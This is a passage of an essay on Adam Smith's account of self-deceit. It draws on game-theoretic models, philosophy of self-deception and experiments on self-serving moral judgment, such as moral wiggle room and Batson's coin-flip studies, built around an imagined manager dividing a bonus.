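Francis Hutcheson, Smith's old professor, held that knowledge never moves anyone to act without some feeling or desire. Bréban and Jaffro consider this the most important of the three objections, and Smith accepted its premise. He thought reason forms the general rules by induction but can't make anything attractive for its own sake. He also admitted that a person may know the rules of virtue perfectly and still break them, because passion sometimes drives him to it and sometimes seduces him into it. The manager may therefore know her rule, see that it applies, and still take the 70 points. The rule can hold her back only if she feels something about breaking it.

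### Regret, and a game between two selves

She might, for example, anticipate regret. In *Self-Command in Adam Smith's Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Meardon and Ortmann (1996) take society's moral rules as given and ask why a self-interested person would obey them. They try to show that the prospect of regret is enough, without any concern for others. Their running example is the tennis player John McEnroe, whose tantrums grew rarer with age. The article is now a chapter of Ortmann and Walraevens's *Adam Smith's System* (2022).

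In this game, the Man Yesterday acts and the Man Today judges him. The Man Today can either look back on the act routinely, with little thought, or make what the article calls a real evaluation, which is honest and painful. Each cell gives the Man Yesterday's payoff first, then the Man Today's.

| | Routine evaluation | Real evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| **Proper act** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Improper act** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

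The payoffs are feelings. Both players feel the pleasure of deserving praise and the pain of deserving blame. Only the Man Yesterday enjoys giving in to the passion, which is worth 3, and only the Man Today can enjoy having atoned, which is also worth 3. Suppose the manager takes the 70 points and afterwards avoids thinking about it. Each self feels a little blame, worth −1, so the Man Yesterday ends up with 2 and the Man Today with −1. If she examines the act honestly, the blame grows to −3, which cancels the Man Yesterday's pleasure and the Man Today's relief at atoning, so both get 0. An even split gives each self 1 if she takes it for granted, but 0 if she examines it at length, because Meardon and Ortmann count close study of one's own good deeds as vanity.

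If the two selves play only once, the improper act is the safer choice for the Man Yesterday. It earns him 2 instead of 1 if the Man Today doesn't look closely, and leaves him no worse off if the Man Today does. The Man Today expects this, so he evaluates honestly and gets 0 instead of −1. Both end up with 0, although both would have preferred the outcome where each gets 1.

Repeating the game changes the result. Meardon and Ortmann suppose that the Man Today follows a trigger strategy. He evaluates routinely for as long as the Man Yesterday behaves, but after a single improper act he evaluates honestly in every later round. Let *r* be the rate at which the Man Yesterday discounts each further round. Behaving properly for ever is then worth

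1 + 1/(1 + *r*) + 1/(1 + *r*)² + … = 1 + 1/*r*,

while misbehaving is worth 2 now and nothing afterwards. Proper conduct pays better whenever *r* is less than 1. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a round, it is worth 11 against 2. The trigger strategy is harsher than any real conscience, and the article grants this. Milder strategies can also support good conduct while allowing an occasional lapse, which fits McEnroe better.

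The article rules out the lasting self-deceit that Bréban and Jaffro find in Smith, in which a person keeps misbehaving and never regrets it, but only because its game sets such a high reward for atonement. The Man Today loses 1 if he looks away from an improper act. If he faces it, he loses 3 but gains 3 by atoning, so the game assumes that an honest reckoning leaves him better off. Meardon and Ortmann take the reward for atonement from Smith's account of criminals whom nobody suspected, and who confessed to reconcile themselves with mankind. But to atone, the manager would have to lose 20 points and apologize. If atonement were worth only 1 to her, the Man Today would end up with −2 by facing the act, and would do better to look away. The Man Yesterday, expecting no scrutiny, would take the 2. Neither would then have any reason to change, however long the game went on, and the threat of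 honest evaluation would be empty.

A second difficulty concerns the discount rate, *r*. Bréban and Jaffro point out that Smith thought distant pleasures move us very little. He says a pleasure ten years away could never balance one we can have today unless a sense of propriety supported it. Someone in a rage may hardly count next week at all, and if his discount rate is high enough, the promise of a clear conscience won't restrain him. On Bréban and Jaffro's reading, people are restrained by a feeling they have at the time of acting.

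### Reverence, and where it can lead

Bréban and Jaffro call such feelings "deontic emotions", meaning emotions about keeping or breaking rules. The main one is reverence for the rule itself, often accompanied by fear and hope about the consequences. The cold-tempered man visits his benefactor because he wants to do what the rule of gratitude requires. He also escapes blame, but that isn't his aim.

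Suppose, in the payoff table, that breaking the rule hurts the Man Yesterday at the moment he does it, lowering his payoff by more than 1. The improper act now earns him less than 1 if nobody looks closely and less than 0 if somebody does. Proper conduct is then better even in a single round, whether or not the Man Today would have looked away. Reverence can therefore restrain someone who would never have felt regret, provided he recognises that the act breaks the rule.

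Bréban and Jaffro conclude that a rule can govern conduct only if it is a norm that people share, habit has fixed it, and breaking it arouses emotion. It also helps greatly if people believe that the rule comes from outside them. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the sirens' song, but Smith's book describes no such physical restraint. A rule that someone merely believes to be external lies between a physical restraint and a private resolution, because she could release herself from it but it doesn't seem to her that she can.

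For Smith, the most powerful belief of this kind is that the rules are God's laws, and that God will reward those who keep them and punish those who don't. Bréban and Jaffro think this belief works more by making the expected punishment certain than by making it worse, since a god who sees everything can't overlook an offence. They think most people need such support, though they don't think reverence strictly requires it.

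On this account, people protect themselves from self-deceit partly by believing in divine laws, and that belief may itself be mistaken. Smith would not have put it that way, because he says that philosophy confirms the belief. A manager without religion could still truthfully regard her rule as coming from outside herself, since other people hold it too. But she would have much less reason than a believer to expect a penalty for breaking it when nobody will review the split.

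Reverence for a rule has a more serious drawback, because its strength doesn't depend on whether the rule is right. Smith says that religion, which gives the rules of duty their greatest authority, "is alone capable of distorting our ideas of them in any considerable degree". His example is Voltaire's tragedy *Mahomet*. Two innocent young people, Seid and Palmira, are told that God demands the death of an old man whom they revere and who, unknown to them, is their father. They feel compassion and gratitude towards him and agonize over killing him, but they do it out of a sense of duty. They discover the fraud immediately afterwards. Smith thinks we should pity people who go wrong in this way, as long as religion really did mislead them and was not a cover for something worse.

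Smith also imagines a Catholic during the massacre of St Bartholomew who believes it his duty to kill Protestants but, overcome by compassion, saves some of them. Smith is glad of the result but withholds full approval, because the man acted from what he himself regarded as weakness.

Seid and the man of furious resentment each have a strong feeling that conflicts with a rule they revere, so as far as either can tell, their positions are much the same. The resentful man ought to obey his rule and Seid ought to break his, but neither can tell this from how sacred his rule seems. People who have stopped consulting the spectator are likely to mistake a sound protest from him for the kind of temptation the rule was meant to help them resist.

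Smith thought that almost nothing except false religion could mislead conscience so badly, and that in other matters common sense would keep people close to the right course. But his own discussion of war suggests that rules can also mislead conscience without religious backing, if people on the same side approve of them. Armies seize the goods of peaceable citizens, burn their houses, and murder or capture those who resist, all "in the most perfect conformity to what are called the laws of nations".

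### Thinking about the rules

Fleischacker argues that thinking about a rule, the obvious way to find out whether it is a bad one, is also risky. Suppose I am jealous of a colleague and want to tell people about his unsavoury past. I could ask whether I am acting from jealousy, or I could ask what the rule against gossip is for and whether its purpose allows an exception here. I tell myself that people need to know about some kinds of misconduct so that they don't trust the wrong person. That is a respectable argument about what everyone should do, but working on it lets me avoid examining my own conduct.

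Smith made a similar complaint about casuistry, moral writing that tries to settle exactly what each virtue requires in each kind of case. He found its books useless and tiresome, and said that many of them teach us to "chicane with our consciences". Fleischacker explains that false precision does harm because a precise rule of generosity has to be one that everybody can meet. It therefore requires very little, and those who meet it can think themselves generous. He extends the charge to moral philosophy as a whole, because it requires people to step back from the rules they live by just when they most need to feel attached to them. Smith thought that novelists and playwrights often taught better than philosophers, and Fleischacker agrees. A play whose plot resembles your own situation is hard to watch without discomfort.

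Fleischacker argues partly from what moral problems are usually like. He says he has almost never faced the dilemmas found in ethics textbooks. He has felt tempted to tell a ticket seller that his children are younger than they are, or to overcharge his university for expenses, and he knew perfectly well what was right. If the manager knows that the work was equal, her situation is similar, and any theory she develops about the rewards of responsibility is probably an excuse.

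But the charge can't hold against all moral theorising, because somebody has to notice when a rule is bad. Smith could not have condemned slavery if nobody had stepped back from the customs of their society. Fleischacker allows that philosophy may help with new or confusing problems, and that it can answer the bad philosophy that tempts people to abandon morality. He also suggests an approach he finds in Smith, in which people work out rules in response to what others do and simply apply them when their own turn comes. The manager could think about how to divide bonuses in a month when she has none to divide, but this would help less than it seems to, because she divides them every year and knows which rule would pay her more.

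In 2001 Fleischacker faced a harder decision. His mother was dying of lung cancer that had spread to her brain, and he and his sister disagreed about giving her a dose of morphine that would relieve her pain but almost certainly shorten her life. She had said she wanted to live as long as possible, but before her illness she had said she would never want to struggle on for a little extra time. He turned to Jewish law and to his rabbi because he didn't trust himself to reach an unselfish decision alone. He writes that practically any set of rules might have helped check self-deceit, and he doesn't claim that Jewish law supplied the right ones.

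## How one mind can deceive itself, and what limits it

If self-deception works like an ordinary lie, it should be impossible. Suppose the manager tells her boss that she did most of the work, although she knows that she and her colleague did equal amounts. The lie can succeed because she knows the truth and her boss doesn't. To deceive herself in the same way, she would have to know the truth and not know it at the same time.

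The manager must believe as the liar that the work was equal and as the dupe that it wasn't. Philosophers call the problem of holding these contradictory beliefs at once the static paradox. The dynamic paradox is that she can't carry out the deception without knowing what she is doing, yet a trick shouldn't work on someone who knows about it. Smith's account faces this second paradox when the manager revives her old grudge on purpose.

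According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), a minority of philosophers doubt that the idea of self-deception is coherent. Most accept that people deceive themselves, and try to explain how.

### Dividing the mind

Some philosophers still compare self-deception to lying but separate the liar from the dupe in time. In the encyclopedia's example, an official breaks the law, destroys the records and writes false diary entries, knowing that her memory will fade. When investigators question her a year later, she relies on the diary and sincerely believes she had no part in the crime. She never holds both beliefs at once, and her plan works because she has forgotten it. Most self-deception is quicker, though. An author can persuade herself that her article is excellent while reading a referee's accurate account of its flaws.

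The American philosopher Donald Davidson proposed that a boundary within the mind keeps a self-deceiver's conflicting attitudes and intentions apart. Someone can hold two conflicting beliefs without ever putting them together, but self-deceit is harder to explain because the unwelcome belief seems to supply the motive. In the encyclopedia's example, a Nazi official recognises that his actions implicate him in serious evil, and this makes him want to believe otherwise. The recognition has to keep influencing him while staying out of his sight. Some philosophers have supposed that a second agent inside him, with its own beliefs and intentions, does the deceiving. Davidson's proposal is more modest, since it requires only a boundary.

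Smith also divided the self in two, but his examiner has to see what the agent did, whereas Davidson's boundary has to hide something from part of the mind. If the manager's mind contains such a boundary, the onlooker she imagines will know only what the deceived part of her knows. He could be perfectly fair and still approve of the 70–30 split.

The weakness of this solution is that it has to assume a boundary within the mind. The encyclopedia reports a consensus, even among philosophers who think that people deceive themselves intentionally, that an explanation shouldn't invent divisions of the mind that nothing else requires. Some experiments suggest that people can pursue goals flexibly without being aware of them, which might give an independent reason to accept the division, but philosophers disagree about whether those experiments apply to self-deception.

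### Bias without a plan

Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, drops the comparison with lying. People say "unless I am deceived" when they only mean "unless I am mistaken". When Mele told his son that some keys were on the desk, wrongly believing it himself, he deceived his son in this weaker sense without intending to. If people deceive themselves in the same sense, neither paradox arises. The manager need never have believed that the work was equal, and she needs no plan to believe otherwise. She deceives herself if her wish for the points biases how she treats the evidence and she ends up with a false belief that her evidence doesn't support.

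Mele describes several ways this can happen. A wish can make people misread evidence against what they want to believe, or even count it in favour. In one of Mele's examples, Sid is in love with a classmate, and when she mentions her steady boyfriend, he decides that she is playing hard to get. A wish can also work through habits of thought that people have whatever they wish for. Vivid information comes to mind more easily than dull information, and people testing a hypothesis tend to look for cases that confirm it. The manager remembers her own late evenings vividly, and if she asks herself whether she carried the project, she will search her memory for evenings when she did.

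In a 1987 experiment that Mele describes, the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave 161 students an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, and less convinced than men. Among the men, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones. When Kunda made the danger sound modest, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared. The threatened women may have read the article more critically than the others, or less carefully. Mele points out that neither explanation requires them to have first believed the article and then persuaded themselves it was wrong.

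This approach also makes Smith's story about the old grudge less puzzling. The manager goes over the meeting deliberately, but she may only be trying to decide how her colleague has treated her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes agentism, the position that self-deceivers do act intentionally, for instance by setting out to find a flaw in unwelcome evidence, while believing that they are after the truth. This doesn't fit Smith's words perfectly, since a person who rouses old hatreds "by artifice" sounds more calculating.

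Critics of Mele ask why people don't end up believing everything they would like to be true. He answers that people weigh evidence according to which mistake would be worse for them. The manager loses nothing if she wrongly decides that 70 points is fair, because nobody will review the split, but she loses 20 points if she wrongly decides that it's unfair. So she accepts weak evidence that it's fair and demands strong evidence that it's unfair. An auditor who fined managers for unfair splits would change what she stands to lose, and on this account she would start to read the same records differently.

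Mele has more trouble explaining why the manager leaves the folder shut. If she really believes that she did most of the work, she should enjoy reading the records. Critics take such behaviour as a sign that self-deceivers know the truth at some level. Mele replies that a suspicion is enough to explain it. The manager can believe that she did most of the work, think there is a real chance that she didn't, and prefer not to find out. This seems an adequate explanation of the shut folder. It is less convincing when someone's whole conduct contradicts what they say. Some philosophers think such people aren't deceived and are just avoiding a thought.

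### Persuading oneself in order to persuade others

The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers have proposed that evolution favoured people who deceived themselves because they were better at deceiving others. Liars give themselves away through nervousness and the effort of keeping two stories straight, and they face retaliation if caught. Someone who believes the false story avoids the nervousness and the effort, and has an excuse if the truth comes out.

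The encyclopedia lists several objections. People are poor at detecting lies, so a liar would gain little by believing the lie. Some data suggest that others trust habitual self-deceivers less. Self-deceivers often fool only themselves. A liar who simply didn't care about the truth would do just as well, and would still have accurate beliefs to act on.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that belief helps persuasion. Schwardmann and van der Weele's *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes a laboratory study in which people took an intelligence test and then bet money on how well they had done. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others of their ability were more confident. The researchers also altered some participants' confidence and found that greater confidence made people more persuasive.

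This is difficult to study outside the laboratory because people usually argue for what they already believe. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, avoided this problem by studying four international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. The debaters know this, so having to defend a motion gives them no reason to view it more favourably.

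The 473 debaters learned the motion and their side, had 15 minutes to prepare without research, and answered a survey just before they spoke. They estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, for example, one statement gave a figure for how many Britons saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. They also estimated the chance that teams on their side would win the same debate in other rooms. Accurate estimates improved their chances of winning a cash prize. Finally, the debaters divided a donation between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

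Before the debaters had a side to defend, the two groups held the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs differed by 7 percentage points, with each group leaning towards the facts that suited its case. Their confidence in the two sides differed by 6 points. Their donations showed no clear difference until after the debate. An hour of listening to the other side did not clearly narrow any of these gaps, although the debaters learned more of their opponents' arguments. At the two online competitions, about 80 per cent of the post-debate gap in factual beliefs remained at the end of the preliminary rounds, on the second day.

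Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. This is only weak evidence against Mele's explanation, which appeals to the consequences of mistakes, because even at the higher stakes the bias cost a debater only about 2 euros on average. The shifts were about a fifth of the average size in comparable laboratory studies. More experienced debaters shifted their factual beliefs about half as much as the others did, but their confidence shifted no less.

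Schwardmann and his colleagues asked the competitions' adjudicators, who are usually seasoned debaters, to predict how debaters on each side would answer. The adjudicators expected the two sides to differ by 10 points in factual beliefs and 8 in confidence, so the debating community knows about the bias and still falls for it. This fits Fleischacker's observation that people can know a feeling distorts their view and still trust that view.

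The debaters persuaded themselves in a fairly ordinary way. On average they thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and this imbalance accounted for 14 per cent of the shift in factual beliefs and 44 per cent of the shift in confidence. They had good reason to prepare one-sidedly, since that was their task, but they failed to allow for it when they estimated the truth. This fits Mele's description of people who treat evidence in a biased way without intending to deceive.

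The competitions offer less support to von Hippel and Trivers. Debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their assigned side scored slightly higher, but the result was only marginally significant. Schwardmann and colleagues add that their design can't show whether self-persuasion is a strategy for winning arguments or a by-product of preparing them.

Steven Byrnes, who proposed Approval Reward, accepts that motivated reasoning is real and important but rejects the strategic theory. He doubts that genes could produce the ignorance it requires. He compares the task to editing the code that trains an image-recognition program so that the program ends up confused about the shape of one particular car's tyres and nothing else, without controlling which pictures it learns from. Byrnes says no such edit exists. In his view, the human cortex also learns its concepts from scratch, so genes have no way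 to target a particular one. Even if people would benefit from not knowing why they laugh, he thinks evolution couldn't have arranged for that specific ignorance.

The objection is strong against theories that say people are blind to specific facts about themselves, but weaker against a general disposition, such as a tendency to find whatever one is arguing for more believable. That tendency would apply to any topic a person was arguing about, so it would not need a built-in list of topics. The debaters came to hold convenient beliefs even about income share agreements, which are too recent to have shaped human evolution. A version of von Hippel and Trivers's theory could therefore survive, but it would look much like ordinary motivated reasoning with an account of how it evolved.

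It would also have to explain why the manager deceives herself when nobody will review the split. In that case, she has only the onlooker she imagines to persuade.

### Seeming objective to oneself

Kunda thought that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and believe it only if they can find enough support. Their reasoning has to look objective to them. They don't notice that they searched their memories for one kind of evidence, or that they accepted a rule of inference they would have questioned if it had supported the opposite conclusion.

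Mele reached a similar view through philosophy. The philosopher Richard Holton had objected that someone who ignores evidence against a cherished belief and cheerfully admits it is wilfully ignorant but not self-deceived. In later work Mele therefore added the condition that self-deceivers reach their belief by reasoning that seems careful and critical to them, and that they wrongly think they have conducted it properly.

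Kunda's dispassionate observer is very like Smith's impartial spectator. Because the manager needs his approval, she can't believe just anything. She would struggle to convince him that she deserves all 100 points for equal work. But he hears only her evidence. Konow notes that self-serving bias works chiefly through the information people collect and recall, and that they construct the spectator from this same information. Kunda's constraint therefore limits the manager only as far as the facts are hard to distort. She has plenty of room to favor herself when she is weighing late evenings, difficult clients and a meeting that went badly last spring, but she would have little if she and her colleague had folded letters and she could count the two piles.

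### The price of a convenient belief

Konow (2000), in *Fair Shares*, turned this kind of limit into a cost that people weigh against others. His model describes someone who divides a sum of money with another person who has no say. She chooses how much to take, and she also chooses what to believe about how much it would be fair to take. Her satisfaction is:

the value of her share
− her discomfort at taking more than she believes is fair
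− the cost of believing something other than her honest view

Her honest view is what she would think fair if she had no stake. Under Konow's theory of fairness, that is an equal split when the work was equal. The discomfort is cognitive dissonance, the unpleasant tension between two conflicting thoughts, and here it amounts to guilt. Each penalty rises more and more steeply as the gap that causes it widens. The second penalty covers the effort of finding arguments for the convenient belief and the displeasure of rationalising. Without it, Konow notes, she could decide that taking everything was fair and do so with a good conscience. He thinks people can't do this because their beliefs are "not arbitrarily pliable" and have to fit with other things they know.

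Konow left the exact size of these terms open. To see how they interact, suppose the manager has 100 points to divide, takes *x* of them, and believes that *f* would be a fair share for her. Her honest view is 50. With made-up numbers for the two penalties, she chooses *x* and *f* to maximise

*x* − 0.05(*x* − *f*)² − 0.1(*f* − 50)².

Each extra point is worth 1 to her. Guilt grows with the square of the gap between *x* and *f*, so when the gap reaches 10, taking one more point would add about as much guilt as the point is worth. She therefore takes 10 points more than she believes is fair. Raising *f* reduces her guilt but adds strain, because it moves her further from her honest view of 50. At 55, raising *f* further would add about as much strain as it would remove guilt, so she comes to believe that 55 is fair and takes 65. Her guilt, the middle term, is 0.05 × 10² = 5.

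A manager who couldn't deceive herself at all would keep *f* at 50 and take 60. Her guilt would also be 5. In this example, self-deceit doesn't make the manager feel better, because she takes enough extra to cancel the relief it gives her.

Now suppose that self-deceit is easier, perhaps because nobody kept proper records of who did what. If the 0.1 falls to 0.02, the best choice is to believe that 75 is fair and take 85. The gap is still 10, so her guilt is still 5. Changing the 0.1 doesn't affect the gap, which depends only on how much each point is worth to her and how sharply guilt hurts. She therefore can't tell from her guilt that her belief about fairness has moved five times as far from her honest view as in the first case.

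The exact equality comes from the simplifying assumption that the 85th point is worth as much to her as the first. In Konow's own version, each further point is worth a little less. A manager who deceives herself more easily takes more, so she cares less about the next point and stops at a smaller gap between what she takes and what she thinks is fair. She feels less guilt than a more honest manager, although she has taken more.

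Konow's version also implies that someone who finds guilt more painful will take less but deceive herself more. Because she has taken less, the next point is worth more to her, so she will put up with more strain to justify it. In the extreme case, guilt is so painful that she never takes more than she believes is fair. With the first set of numbers, she would believe that 55 was fair, take 55, and feel no guilt. A perfectly honest and fair manager would take 50 and feel no guilt either. So a manager can tell from her conscience whether she has kept to her standard, but not how far the standard has moved.

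### When the belief becomes the starting point

Konow modelled a single decision, but the manager divides a bonus every year, and the outcome over time depends on whether she remembers her honest view that 50 is fair. If she does, she will believe each year that 55 is fair and take 65. If she forgets, last year's convenient belief becomes this year's honest one. In the second year, the strain of self-deceit then depends on how far her belief moves from 55 instead of from 50, so she comes to believe that 60 is fair and takes 70. In the third year she believes that 65 is fair and takes 75. Nothing in her reasoning would stop her share from growing until she took all 100 points.

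Konow cites research that makes this somewhat plausible. In a study of weight loss, Danny Axsom and Joel Cooper found that the effects of reducing dissonance lasted for a year and may even have grown. But a lasting belief doesn't show that its owner has lost the honest view behind it. Mele describes an author named Don who decides that the referees of his rejected paper misunderstood it. A few weeks later, he rereads their comments in a more impartial mood and sees that they were right. Don could recover his honest view once his disappointment had faded. The manager has fewer chances to recover hers, because her interest in the points doesn't fade and each year brings a new bonus to justify.

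Other people can help her. Suppose that before each bonus she talks to somebody who has no stake in it and knows how much work she and her colleague did, and that each conversation halves her accumulated error. This is outside correction, since the feedback doesn't pass through her imagination. After the first year her belief is 5 points too high. The conversation brings the error down to 2.5, she adds another 5, and in the second year she believes 57.5 is fair. In later years her error approaches 10 points, where each conversation removes the same 5 points that she adds. Her belief settles at 60 and her share at 70.

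| Year | Believed fair, no correction | Share taken | Guilt | Believed fair, half corrected | Share taken | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 65 | 5 | 55 | 65 | 5 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 5 | 57.5 | 67.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 70 | 80 | 5 | 59.4 | 69.4 | 5 |
| 8 | 90 | 100 | 5 | 60 | 70 | 5 |
| 10 | 95.6 | 100 | 1 | 60 | 70 | 5 |

Weaker correction leaves a larger error. If the conversations corrected only a quarter of the error, her belief would settle at 70 and her share at 80. Even if they corrected all of it, she would believe that 55 was fair when she divided the points, because she deceives herself again each year after the conversation.

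Without correction, her guilt stays at 5 for eight years while her share rises from 65 points to 100. After that she can't take any more, but her belief keeps moving towards what she takes, so her guilt fades to only 1 by the tenth year. By then, the manager who talks to someone every year takes 70 points, and her guilt is still 5.

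## Experiments on self-serving moral judgment

The manager and the numbers in that table are invented, but economists and psychologists have put thousands of people in positions like hers, usually with a few dollars at stake. Researchers can't observe anyone's honest view directly, so they compare people who stand to gain from a judgment with people who don't, or people who can avoid an unwelcome fact with people who can't. A common set-up is the dictator game, in which one participant, the dictator, divides money with a stranger who has no say.

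These experiments show judgment going wrong at different stages, from collecting the facts to remembering the act. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) adds a distinction that applies at every stage. People can shape their beliefs about what an act does, which misinforms the inner judge, or their beliefs about which norm applies to it, which changes the judge's standards.

### Choosing not to know

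In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) gave dictators two options. Option A paid the dictator $6 and a stranger $1, and option B paid each of them $5. When dictators could see these amounts, 74 per cent chose B.

In another version, 32 dictators knew that A would pay them $6 and B would pay them $5, but not what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, in which case A was better for both people. Dictators could click a button to find out for free. Forty-four per cent didn't click, and 86 per cent of those chose A. Among the dictators who clicked and learned that A would leave the stranger with $1, only 25 per cent chose it.

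The result has held up well. *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness? A comment* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40 per cent avoided easily available information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everybody had the information. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) found that across 14 studies using the original game, 45 per cent of participants stayed ignorant, almost exactly the original figure. But the rate in individual studies ranged from 16 to 73 per cent, and a few studies, including some in Norway, found no effect.

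It is harder to say why people don't click. Dana and his colleagues thought ignorance gave people an excuse, but some people may be lazy, confused or not paying attention. To separate these explanations, Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, ran the same game but added a condition in which the money that would have gone to the chooser went to another stranger. A chooser in that condition gains nothing by staying ignorant, and one who cares about looking fair can click and then choose fairly without giving up any money.

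Across four studies, 62 to 72 per cent of people stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, and 41 to 55 per cent did so when it wasn't. Exley and Kessler conclude that concern for one's image, including self-image, explains at most 19 to 34 per cent of the ignorance. Earlier researchers had usually taken the share who stayed ignorant and subtracted the share who chose selfishly when they knew the payoffs. On the same data, that method would have attributed more than half of the ignorance to image.

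Much of the rest seems to be inertia. Exley and Kessler made the first player's payment the same under both options, which removed the conflict, and 43 to 47 per cent of people still didn't look. When people had to click either to see the information or to decline it, 20 to 25 per cent declined. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, had found something similar in the original game, where 45 per cent stayed ignorant when they had to click to become informed, 25 per cent when they had to click either way, and 3 per cent when they had to click to remain ignorant.

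So the manager's shut folder is weaker evidence of self-deceit than it looks, because she may have left it shut just to avoid the effort of opening it. If an assistant had put the two records on her desk, she would have had to push them away, and few people seem willing to do that. But the shut folder can give her an excuse whatever her reason. In Exley and Kessler's first three studies, the option to stay ignorant raised selfish choices by at least 20 percentage points, although most of the ignorance had nothing to do with image.

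Participants in these experiments could keep evidence from the inner judge without adopting a new standard or a false belief. Spiekermann mentions a less damning possibility from his work with Weiss, that some people think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. A dictator with that norm can take the $6 with a clear conscience and without deceiving herself, although the norm works in her favor. A few people stay ignorant for good reasons. Grossman and Hua describe experiments in which some participants avoided seeing their own payoffs so they wouldn't be tempted to abandon the generous option.

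### Thinking worse of the other person

Smith thought that people revive old hatreds to avoid seeing how badly they have behaved. Di Tella and colleagues found something similar in *Conveniently Upset* (2015), using a modified dictator game. While the dictator divided some tokens, the recipient could accept a side payment that reduced the total available to the pair. Some dictators could take a large share of the recipient's tokens and others only a small one. The recipients didn't know about this difference, so the dictators had no reason to expect it to affect how recipients behaved.

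The dictators who could take more did so. They were also more likely to believe that their recipient would accept the side payment, and they guessed that a larger share of recipients would behave unfairly. Konow (2012), in *Adam Smith and the Modern Science of Ethics*, considers this a large self-serving bias.

The dictators may not have changed their standard. Most people think it fair to give less to someone who is about to cheat them, and an impartial spectator might well agree. The dictators seem to have changed their beliefs about the recipient until this reasonable rule allowed them to take the tokens. The manager does the same when she revives her grudge.

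The experiment doesn't match Smith's example exactly. He describes a person who stirs up anger about something that really happened, in order to live with an act already done. The dictators formed a low opinion of a stranger with whom they had no history, and they reported a belief, not a passion. If anything, this makes the result more striking, because the dictators, unlike the manager, had no real grievance to exaggerate.

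### Judging one's own act

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied how people apply a standard to facts they already have. In *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), they asked participants to assign two tasks, one to themselves and one to another participant. One task offered a chance to win $30 in a raffle, and the other was dull and offered nothing. The other participant would never know who had made the assignment. Sixteen of 20 people took the better task, though only one of them said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do.

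In the next study, the experimenters remarked that most people thought it fairest to give both participants an equal chance, and they supplied a coin. Ten of 20 people flipped it, in private, and nine of those ten ended up with the better task. With a fair coin, nine or more of ten flippers would win the better task only about once in 93 tries. Sie (2015) reports in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* that the people who got the better task after flipping rated the morality of their choice at 7.11 on a nine-point scale, while those who hadn't used the coin rated theirs at 3.56.

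Batson calls this moral hypocrisy. In *Moral masquerades* (2008), he defines its goal as appearing moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices that being moral requires. He thinks people can fully reach this goal only by deceiving themselves.

Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, asked how people who flipped a coin to assign tasks could favour themselves and still think they had acted morally. The flippers might have misread what they had done, for instance by forgetting which side of the coin stood for which task, so the experimenters labelled the sides with the two assignments. The results were just as lopsided. That left the possibility that people knew how the coin had landed but didn't compare what they did with the standard they had accepted.

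To test this, the experimenters hung a mirror in the room, because earlier work had found that seeing themselves makes people more self-aware and less likely to cheat. With the mirror there, the coin flips came out fair. Sie reports that even among people who didn't flip, the share taking the better task dropped to 62 per cent. Smith had compared society to a mirror in which people first see their own character, and in this experiment an ordinary mirror seems to have had some of the same effect.

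In a further study, the experimenters kept the mirror but no longer mentioned a fair way of assigning the tasks before people chose. Self-awareness now brought people's standards closer to their behaviour instead of improving it, and they acted less morally than before. Of the fifteen or so people in this condition, four said that taking the better task for oneself was the most moral choice, and five said there was no morally right way to divide the tasks.

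On Batson's reading, self-examination can either correct an act or corrupt the judge, depending on whether the person already has a definite standard in mind. This would support Smith's view that people need to settle their rules before they are tempted. It would also mean that telling the manager to examine her own conduct could backfire. If she has no settled rule about bonuses, she may feel uncomfortable about the 70 points and relieve the discomfort by deciding that 70 is fair.

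Sie thinks Batson has misread the participants. She imagines someone who kneels to help a stranger pick up groceries and finds an expensive bracelet. If another helper arrives a moment later, few people would think the finder had to toss a coin for it. The participant who gets to assign the tasks might be a lucky finder too. On this view, the experimenters suggested that fairness required an equal chance, and people repeated the idea because it sounded like the right answer. When nobody suggested it, facing the mirror may have led people to give a more honest account of the norms they live by.

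Her objection weakens the claim that participants' standards shifted in the mirror study, because it isn't clear what those standards were to begin with. It explains less of the coin-flip results. Participants didn't have to flip the coin, so those who flipped, lost and took the better task anyway broke a procedure they had chosen themselves.

Whether these people deceived themselves is a separate question. Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives* (2002), found no support for the worry that honest winners, who had every right to feel good, were raising the average rating. They secretly watched the flips, so they could pick out people who had lost and taken the better task anyway. Sie reports that this group rated the morality of their choice at 5.56, against 3.89 for people who took the task without flipping. The flip made them feel better about their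 choice, but 5.56 is barely above the middle of the scale, so they don't seem to have been convinced that they had acted well.

*Moral hypocrisy: Self-deception or impression management?* describes four further studies, with 320 participants, which found hypocrisy in dictator games as well. People accepted a supposedly fair coin only if they could fudge the result, which suggests they knew in advance that they might do so. But Sie describes another of Batson's experiments in which 80 per cent of those who wanted to use a coin let the experimenter flip it, leaving themselves no chance to cheat. When the dull task came with mild electric shocks, the figure fell to 25 per cent, and half the participants took the better task without any pretence. These people apparently intended to be fair until that meant risking shocks.

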